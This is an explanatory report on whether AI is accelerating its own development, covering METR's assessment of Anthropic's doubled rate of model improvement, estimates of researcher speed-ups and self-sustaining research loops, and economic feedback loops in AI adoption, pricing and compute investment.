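In the autumn, METR turned from researchers' productivity to how fast the models were improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

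METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. One index point corresponds to roughly the same percentage increase in training compute anywhere on the scale, so steady exponential growth would raise the score at a constant rate, and the faster rise means the growth rate itself has increased.

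Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

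Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation hard to sustain. The result surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

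Anthropic's faster progress could come from buying more chips or hiring better people rather than from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

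### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Anthropic wanted to keep other developers from learning how to speed up their work. METR disclosed the extent of the redactions and warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

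The assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, so the company had a reason to welcome an impressive result. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

Anthropic's earlier public statements make deliberate exaggeration less likely. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A company trying to impress investors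 would be unlikely to have chosen the weaker wording for the public.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

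### Tests with clear answers

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much better models have become at research. Most use tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Research also involves choosing promising directions, which doesn't provide such quick feedback.

Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of METR's tests, with much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks remained exponential. The models did much worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people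 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cunningham and colleagues account for this gap by dividing AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The research loop needs only the narrow abilities, so it could accelerate on tasks such as making training code faster while other abilities improved at their old pace. METR's failed test designs are a more serious problem for the loop, because designing good tests is part of AI research.

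### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind looked for a similar acceleration in its own work and found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

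In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. This need not contradict the October finding. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model and still only keep progress steady as improvements get harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or have used the phrase for any help that AI gives to AI research.

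The two companies may differ in how well they use AI. They also used different indices, and the low end of METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.1, which would be hard to tell from a steady trend. Google DeepMind's result means we can't safely assume that all leading developers have doubled their pace. It also shows that a company can have AI do most of its coding without a visible change in its overall progress.

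### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If Anthropic's progress has doubled, its researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates their speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra notes that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress, or 50 units a year out of 100. If total progress rises to 200 units a year while compute still contributes 50, algorithms have to contribute 150, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two thirds at the start, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not be responsible for all of the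 acceleration.

Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for the research itself, so research speed rises only with the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast with the same chips, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI must provide an ever larger boost just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up reaches about tenfold after several months of rapid progress. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report gains of about twelvefold from the company's internal models.

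A tenfold speed-up in this sense would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because that many people would get in each other's way. Cotra compares the speed-up to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

The same reasoning also works forwards, from researchers to models. The table applies it to the main estimates, assuming that algorithms used to contribute half of all progress and ignoring the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

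| Speed-up of researchers | Basis | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | METR's survey, highest median | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3.2 | Needed for METR's lower figure | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | Needed for doubled progress | 3 | 2 |

Each step reduces the gain, so even the disputed fourfold figure corresponds to overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Working backward from overall progress to researchers' speed, each step magnifies any error. Researchers would be working about three times as fast if METR's true figure is 1.4, and nine times as fast if it is 2.

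Cotra's argument is sound given its assumptions, and it shows that a doubling of progress would be a much bigger event than it sounds. The figure of ten is much less secure. The self-reports of a twelvefold gain add little support, because people have judged such gains badly before. AI could also speed up progress without making researchers much faster, for example by rewriting programs so that the same chips can run more experiments. In that case, part of what Cotra attributes to labour would be a gain in experimental compute. But Kwa's lower estimate dates from July and counts only help with coding, so a higher figure for October is not implausible.

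### The case that the loop is weak

Naam (2026), a technology forecaster and novelist, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same economics in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects it to progress far faster than almost any other technology. But he calculates that the research loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

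His main reason is diminishing returns. He argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra uses the same tendency to argue that AI must already be providing an enormous boost. Both can be right, because when ideas are getting harder to find, faster progress requires a large gain in researchers' productivity, and even that may not be enough on its own to make progress accelerate.

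Naam also argued that the data showed no sign of acceleration. He wrote this in September 2026, before METR published its assessment, and the claim now looks wrong in Anthropic's case. His argument about diminishing returns does not depend on that claim. He also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

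Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They rearrange it so that three factors, multiplied together, must exceed one:

- the return to research, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort
- the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained from better algorithms

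They set the return to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last factor at 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index and a doubling adds about 4.5. The middle factor must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

To see why, suppose that efficiency doubles and the index rises by 4.5 points. If each point increases research effort by about 15 per cent, effort roughly doubles too. With a return of one, that is just enough for efficiency to double again in the same time. If the gain in effort or the return is smaller, later doublings take longer unless people add more researchers or chips.

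Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume that AI gave researchers no net help at that time, which fits METR's trial, and that it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

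ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent per point

This is below the threshold even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also counts only people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If a fourfold gain in labour only doubles total research effort, as in Cotra's model, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent per point. Naam's much wider gap of five to ten times would correspond to a gain in total research effort of only 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same period.

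The threshold is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research, 1.2 to 1.9, would lower it to between 8 and 13 per cent, so the estimate of 9 per cent could already be above it. If part of past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute, the return would be lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues also cite widely differing estimates of how fast efficiency improves, from threefold a year for basic training to tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted.

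A more serious weakness is that 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the first 12 would have added about 6 per cent and each of the last 4 about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The rapid rise in Anthropic's code output since late 2025 suggests a pattern like this.

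### Doubled progress from a loop below the threshold

The estimate of 9 per cent is consistent with METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled, because the threshold concerns what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing. Those inputs are actually growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have risen two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

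A loop below the threshold amplifies this growth, much as the bus company's fares multiplied the effect of the city's money. Suppose more people and chips would by themselves raise the index by 10 points a year, and the three factors multiply to 0.5. The better models then speed up research enough to add 5 points, which lead to another 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. Progress is twice as fast, but it would gradually slow if the AI company stopped adding people and chips.

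At 9 per cent per point, the three factors multiply to 0.56. Once growth settled, the loop would make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without any help from AI. METR's result therefore roughly matches a loop of the strength Cunningham and colleagues estimated, if their 9 per cent figure is not too high. Even a steady tripling of the pace would require a product of only 0.67.

Beyond the threshold, the pace would keep rising. METR compared the average pace of one year with that of the previous 19 months, which can't show whether the pace has levelled off or is still increasing. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

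METR's evidence makes a stronger loop more plausible. If Cotra is right that researchers now work about ten times as fast, the same calculation over 16 index points gives 14 per cent per point, almost at the threshold. That average is too high, because Anthropic's best models have gained more points since Opus 4.8 and labour is only part of research effort. But if the gain rose from fourfold to tenfold within a few months, the latest points added far more than the average.

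Some of the recent acceleration may also come from running AI on many more chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic made a similar shift, part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI comes from using more compute, which the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds constant. The share cannot exceed 100%, so any boost from this source will run out unless the companies can keep buying chips.

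## How use of AI leads to more use

The adoption loop runs through the firms and households that use AI products, whereas the research loop runs inside a few AI companies. Use can lead to more use by making AI cheaper, supplying data that improve it, prompting firms to build tools and skills around it, and putting pressure on their competitors to adopt it. Each of these mechanisms depends on a different condition, though discussions of adoption often merge them. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the research loop.

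### Cheaper AI and the demand for it

When the price of AI work falls, people buy more of it, but they don't necessarily spend more on it. Suppose a law firm pays $1 for an AI summary of each of the 1,000 new contracts it receives a month, and the price halves. The firm still receives 1,000 new contracts, but it now also orders summaries of 400 old ones, so its bill drops from $1,000 to $700. A software company that pays $1 for an AI check of each of its 1,000 riskiest code changes might respond to the same price cut by checking 3,000 changes, which would raise its bill from $1,000 to $1,500.

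Cheaper AI raises total spending on AI when the elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises usage by more than 1 per cent. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

A lower price leads to more use, but this forms a loop only if more use also lowers the price. It could do so by spreading the cost of training a model over more customers, or by attracting competitors to a larger market. If 1 per cent more use lowers the price by 0.3 per cent and the demand elasticity is 1.5, use rises by a further 0.45 per cent, so the loop has a strength of 0.45. At this elasticity every price cut raises spending, but a loop with a strength below 1 only amplifies growth that other causes start.

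AI prices have fallen. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2026 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash offered similar or better quality for $0.10, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The best recent data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of quality there fell by 71 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The average price paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year, so buyers took most of the gain as better models rather than as lower prices. Companies rarely cut the prices of existing models, so the savings came from new ones.

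A growing market seems to attract suppliers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that during 2025 the number of organisations offering models rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. But better technology would have attracted suppliers too, so these figures don't measure the effect of use on price.

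Estimates of the demand elasticity are close to one, the dividing line. Zhang and colleagues put it at about 0.7 for a typical model. This is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, and because a seller facing such inelastic demand could earn more by raising its price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same model at different prices and found a short-run elasticity just above one. That figure includes customers who switch to a cheaper seller, so total demand probably responds less. But it is based on daily price changes, so it misses any response that comes after developers have had time to design new products around cheap AI. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic but finds some evidence that very cheap models led people to use AI for many more tasks.

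Usage has grown far more than any of these elasticities would predict. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose almost 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The quality-adjusted price fell about 27-fold over that period, which would have raised usage about tenfold with an elasticity of 0.7 for the whole market, or about 38-fold with an elasticity of 1.1. The growth doesn't simply reflect OpenRouter's popularity, since its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products.

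Most of the growth therefore needs another explanation, such as new customers, models that can do new kinds of work, and AI agents that use many more tokens per request than a chatbot does. Quality also matters to buyers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the other's share of usage, other things equal. The effect of quality varies with the type of work. In programming, a leading model loses half its share of usage in nine weeks as better ones arrive, whereas in translation its share does not decline.

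### Learning from users

Use also produces data. A company can see which answers people accept, which they correct and which tasks they abandon, and can use this to improve its product and attract more users. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) explains why this loop can be strong at first and then weaken.

In their model, firms use data to predict something uncertain, and better predictions raise the quality of what they sell. Take a bakery that has to decide how many loaves to bake. Part of its forecasting error comes from not knowing its customers, and sales data can remove that part. The rest comes from chance, such as a coach party that stops for lunch. With made-up units for the squared error, and customers whose habits stay the same, the errors might look like this:

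| Days of sales data | Error from lack of knowledge | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The first nine days of data remove three quarters of the error, and the next ninety remove only a little more. Adding 1 per cent more data reduces the error by 0.3 per cent after nine days but by less than 0.05 per cent after ninety-nine, so any feedback loop that depends on these data is much weaker by then.

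A firm with few customers has little data, so its product is poor and attracts few customers. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that such a firm may rationally sell at a loss to collect data, which helps to explain why so many apps are free. They estimate that US GDP between 2003 and 2018 would have been 3 to 6 per cent higher each year if it had included the value of services that customers received in exchange for their data.

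Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, apply the idea to AI that learns to do people's jobs. Whenever people perform a task, they produce data that can train a machine to do it. Suppose 1 per cent more data on a task makes machines 0.5 per cent more productive at it, and a 1 per cent gain in productivity leads the economy to do 1.5 per cent more of that task. Then 1 per cent more data leads the economy to do 0.75 per cent more of the task. In that case, tasks with little data gradually catch up with the others, and machines eventually take over almost everything.

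If the economy responded by doing 3 per cent more of the task, the product would be 1.5, and tasks with plenty of data would pull further and further ahead. Production would concentrate on those tasks, and people would keep doing the others. A stronger loop within each task can therefore leave more of the economy to people. But if data from one task also help with others, enough of these spillovers lead to full automation in the long run, regardless of the other numbers.

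Full automation would still arrive slowly without investment in more machines, because the share of tasks left to people shrinks in proportion to a power of time. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time, going from 10 to 5 per cent would take as long as it took to reach 10 per cent. With continuing investment, the model produces explosive growth, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns. That result relies on the assumption that training data never go out of date, whereas data in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model lose value as the world changes.

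There is no good public measure of how much user data improves today's models. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that a model does not learn from users' feedback as a human worker would. A customer's correction can change the model itself only after the developer retrains it. Developers still want more such data. Farboodi and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI expects AI to train on recordings of professionals at work, and that start-ups are building imitation offices, with email inboxes, where AI can practise.

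Leading models are quickly overtaken, which is indirect evidence against user data giving individual companies a strong advantage. A leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of what it loses. If the leader's users gave it much better training data, rivals should find it harder to overtake. But OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and developers can train a model to imitate the output of a better one. User data could therefore improve AI as a whole without protecting the company that collected it.

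### Tools, training and reorganisation

A firm's first use of AI is often its most expensive. Suppose an insurer spends $80,000 to connect its records to an AI system and set up checks, plus $20,000 to adapt the system to each kind of work. If each application saves $60,000, the first loses $40,000, the second recovers the loss and the third makes a profit. Each new application costs $20,000 instead of $100,000, so the insurer has reason to adopt some that would not have been worth starting with. The insurer stops when the next application would save less than $20,000, which happens sooner if it chose the best ones first.

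This is the kind of spending behind the productivity J-curve, and it can take a long time. Tawil points out that factories needed more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. Firms that adopt AI may have to connect incompatible databases and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Other work recurs with every use. If a system is right 99 per cent of the time and nobody knows where the errors are, staff may still have to check all its output.

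Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some evidence that using AI for one task leads people to use it for others. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20 per cent. Users may have set the tool up for programming and then found other work for it, but better models or new kinds of users could also explain the change, and the study does not separate these causes.

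Knowledge of the subject is an important complement to AI. Novices' sessions met Anthropic's strictest test of success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Anthropic compared similar work of similar value in the same month, so differences in the tasks people chose are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Experts also got more work out of each instruction. People build this knowledge through training and experience in their own field, and using AI does not obviously add to it, so a firm can buy more AI without gaining the knowledge that makes it most useful.

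### Competition and imitation

AI can also spread because adoption by one firm makes waiting more costly for its rivals. Suppose two courier companies each earn $100,000 a year. If one starts using AI to plan its routes, it earns $120,000, while its rival loses customers and earns $60,000. If both adopt AI, competition lowers their prices and each earns $90,000. The first company gains $20,000 by adopting and the second gains $30,000 by following, so one company's adoption increases the other's incentive to adopt. This is true even though both end up earning less than they did at the start, and their customers benefit from the lower prices.

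Losing money to a rival isn't enough to create this pressure. If the company that waited still earned $80,000, it would gain only $10,000 by following. Its rival's adoption would have hurt it and also weakened its reason to adopt. Zhang and colleagues find something similar in an economic model of competing AI developers. With prices held fixed, when one developer improves its AI model, a rival earns less profit and would also gain less from improving its own.

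Tawil describes an experiment that supports the first step in the loop. Researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School randomly chose some early-stage start-ups to receive training in uses of AI, and these firms later earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The result suggests that adopters can gain a large advantage, at least among young firms. It does not show that the extra revenue came from competitors, or that competitors adopted AI in response.

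Firms may also adopt AI because others are doing so. A board might buy chatbot subscriptions after reading about a competitor's AI strategy, even though the competitor has neither cut its costs nor won any customers. Such imitation also spreads AI, but rivals that wait lose nothing, and the spending is easy to cancel if managers later ask for results. Researchers could distinguish imitation from competitive pressure by checking whether firms adopt AI after losing sales to AI users or only after hearing about them. Firms that adopt AI because they expect competitors to benefit later are harder to classify, because they may be acting sensibly before any benefit exists.

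### Trying AI, using it regularly and delegating work

Estimates of AI adoption differ more than tenfold, partly because surveys count different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of executives, conducted with the help of central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. It covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The table combines some of the survey's results with figures the paper cites from the US Census Bureau and surveys of individuals, and with Anthropic's data on coding agents.

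| Kind of use | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | US firms, Census Bureau, December 2025 | 18% |
| Any use | Firms in the executive survey | 69% |
| Any use | Individuals, several surveys | about 50% |
| Use in a typical working week | Executives | 72% |
| More than five hours a week | Executives | 7% |
| Delegated work | Claude Code users, June 2026 | 20 hours a week on average |

The gap between the first two rows is even wider for American firms alone, 78 per cent of which use AI according to the executive survey. This may be partly because the survey gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and older kinds of machine learning. Only 41 per cent of firms in the four countries used AI to generate text. The Census Bureau asks a yes-or-no question, so a firm with one subscription counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI.

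Changes within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. The Census figure rose from 5 per cent in February 2024 to 18 per cent in December 2025, and firms expected it to reach 21 per cent by mid-2026. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year. Across all four countries, 75 per cent of firms expected to use AI within three years, only six percentage points more than already did. If they are right, most future growth in AI use will have to come from firms using it more heavily, and the number of adopters will become a less useful measure of that growth.

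Most people still use AI only lightly at work. Executives averaged 1.5 hours a week, and American employees about 1.8. British executives increased their use by about half during 2025, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week.

People also use AI by delegating, which means setting a goal and letting an agent carry out many steps alone. In Anthropic's sample of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The sample excludes automated runs without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of activity, so it misses some of the most extensive delegation. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents more than doubled between late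 2025 and June 2026.

### Why most executives see no effect

In the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of respondents said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and more than 90 per cent said the same about employment. The average reported productivity gain across all firms was 0.29 per cent over the three years. These results seem puzzling given the growth of coding agents.

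Light use explains much of this. If AI lets an employee do two hours of work in 1.5 hours each week, it saves a little over 1 per cent of a 40-hour week. Few executives would notice that in their sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. The answers also cover a period that ended before most of the recent growth in coding agents. A programmer who spends 20 hours a week with an agent may work very differently than three years ago, but programmers are a small part of most firms.

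Executives may also have missed small effects or credited AI's benefits to something else. But they have forecast their own firms' sales and employment well in the past, and they had no obvious reason to understate AI's effects. The survey is strong evidence that, by the start of 2026, widespread adoption had not yet brought large gains to typical firms.

That result weakens the case that competition has driven most adoption so far. If nine in ten firms see no gain in productivity, few can have become efficient enough through AI to take customers from rivals. It is more likely that firms adopt AI because they expect gains or are imitating other firms. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. American firms expected a productivity gain of about 2.3 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and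 the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate survey, also found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term, although larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces and smaller ones expected modest growth.

The four mechanisms are most likely to be reinforcing adoption already in coding. Programming accounts for half of the usage that OpenRouter can classify, buyers move quickly to better models, and automated tests make some of the checking easier. Whether other office work will follow is uncertain, because much of it lacks such tests. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year and return to many of the same firms, so later rounds could show whether heavy users pull ahead of their competitors, and whether those competitors then use more AI.

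## How use of AI pays for more computing power

Firms pay for AI even though most executives see no effect on their firms' productivity. AI companies spend much of this money on computing power, which improves AI and attracts more use. This investment loop can work even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their model and note that it can describe either the whole economy or a single AI company, for which they consider the effect already self-evident.

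### The links and their delays

Some links take days and others take years. These delays are rough:

| Link | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Use to revenue | Days to a month, since customers pay by usage or by monthly subscription |
| Revenue to capital spending | Months, though companies often commit themselves years ahead |
| Capital spending to working chips | One to three years to build a data centre and connect it to the grid |
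| Chips to better models | Three months to a year of experiments and training |
| Better models to more use | Weeks where customers switch easily, years where firms have to reorganise |

Each cycle therefore takes at least a year and a half. A single company can go faster by renting existing chips, but then others can't use them.

Because of this delay, today's customers pay too late to finance the chips that serve them. A data centre that opened in 2026 needed money in 2024 or 2025, when AI companies earned far less than they do now. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $13.07 billion, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An industry growing this fast has to spend outside money in the expectation that customers will come.

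People who use a chatbot for free add to its costs and bring in no revenue unless the company finds another way to profit from them, such as advertising. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, and that by August they were on course to earn $1 billion a year.

### How a 10 per cent increase ends at 21 per cent

Suppose an AI company rents all its chips and always spends the same share of its revenue on them, so its compute spending follows revenue one for one. Suppose also that 1 per cent more compute brings 0.5 per cent more revenue. The strength of the loop is then 0.5. Now chip rents fall for good, and the same money rents 10 per cent more compute:

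| Round | Compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 104.9 |
| 2 | 115.4 | 107.4 |
| 3 | 118.2 | 108.7 |
| 4 | 119.6 | 109.3 |
| End | 121 | 110 |

The loop roughly doubles the effect of the cheaper chips, and then growth stops. At two years a round, even the first four rounds would take eight years. If an investor had instead paid for 10 per cent more compute for a single year, the gain would shrink to 4.9 per cent in the next round, 2.4 per cent in the one after, and eventually nothing. (Owning the chips would slow this decline, but chips go out of date within a few years and the company has to replace them.)

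Growth could continue if the outside push were repeated, for example through yearly falls in the price of compute. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from the spring of 2026, that compute has historically become about 30 per cent cheaper each year. The same money then buys 43 per cent more compute each year, and a loop with a strength of 0.5 turns that increase into a doubling. This growth is fast but steady, and would end when chips stopped getting cheaper.

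The loop can sustain growth without such help only if 1 per cent more compute brings at least 1 per cent more revenue, or if spending rises faster than revenue. Nobody has properly measured how much revenue rises with compute. By Todd's figures, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If more chips alone had caused the revenue growth, 1 per cent more compute would have brought about 1 per cent more revenue in 2024 and 1.3 per cent more in 2025, which would put the loop at or above the threshold.

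But algorithms improved over the same period. If a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is treated as equivalent to tripling the number of chips, the estimates drop to about 0.5 and 0.7. Even these are probably too high, because they include as an effect of compute every customer who came for another reason, such as a better product or a colleague's recommendation.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

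In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both had grown by nearly half in three months, a pace that would multiply revenue about fivefold in a year if it continued. Anthropic's growth had slowed sharply from more than 140 per cent in the previous quarter.

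In the spring, Todd wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year after catching up with OpenAI, or would slow to the industry's pace. One quarter is not much evidence, but it points to the slower pace. The difference matters for the strength of the loop. If a company buys more chips, builds a better model and wins a rival's customers, its own revenue responds strongly to compute, but the rival's revenue falls. The elasticity of revenue to compute is therefore lower for the industry than for each company.

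OpenAI's revenue then stalled. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. The loop failed at its last step, since OpenAI had a new model to sell but customers did not spend more.

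### Why the companies' figures are hard to compare

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. In an example from *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods follow American accounting rules.

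Whether an AI company counts the cloud providers' share of sales as revenue makes a large difference, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When OpenAI recalculated its annualised revenue for investors using Anthropic's method, which includes that share, the figure rose from $50 billion to about $70 billion. Revenue without that share is more useful for understanding the investment loop, since an AI company cannot buy chips with money that the cloud provider keeps.

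Annualised revenue also differs from actual revenue, because it projects a recent period, often a month, over a full year. If a company earns $2.7 billion, $3.2 billion and $4.1 billion in three successive months, its quarterly revenue is $10 billion, or $40 billion at a yearly rate, but the last month alone gives an annualised figure of about $49 billion. The faster a company grows, the larger the gap between the two figures.

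Profits are harder still. Anthropic's share-offering document, filed in October, allows several answers to the question of whether it made money in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, lists them:

| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.6 billion |
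| Cash flow from operations | +$3.9 billion |

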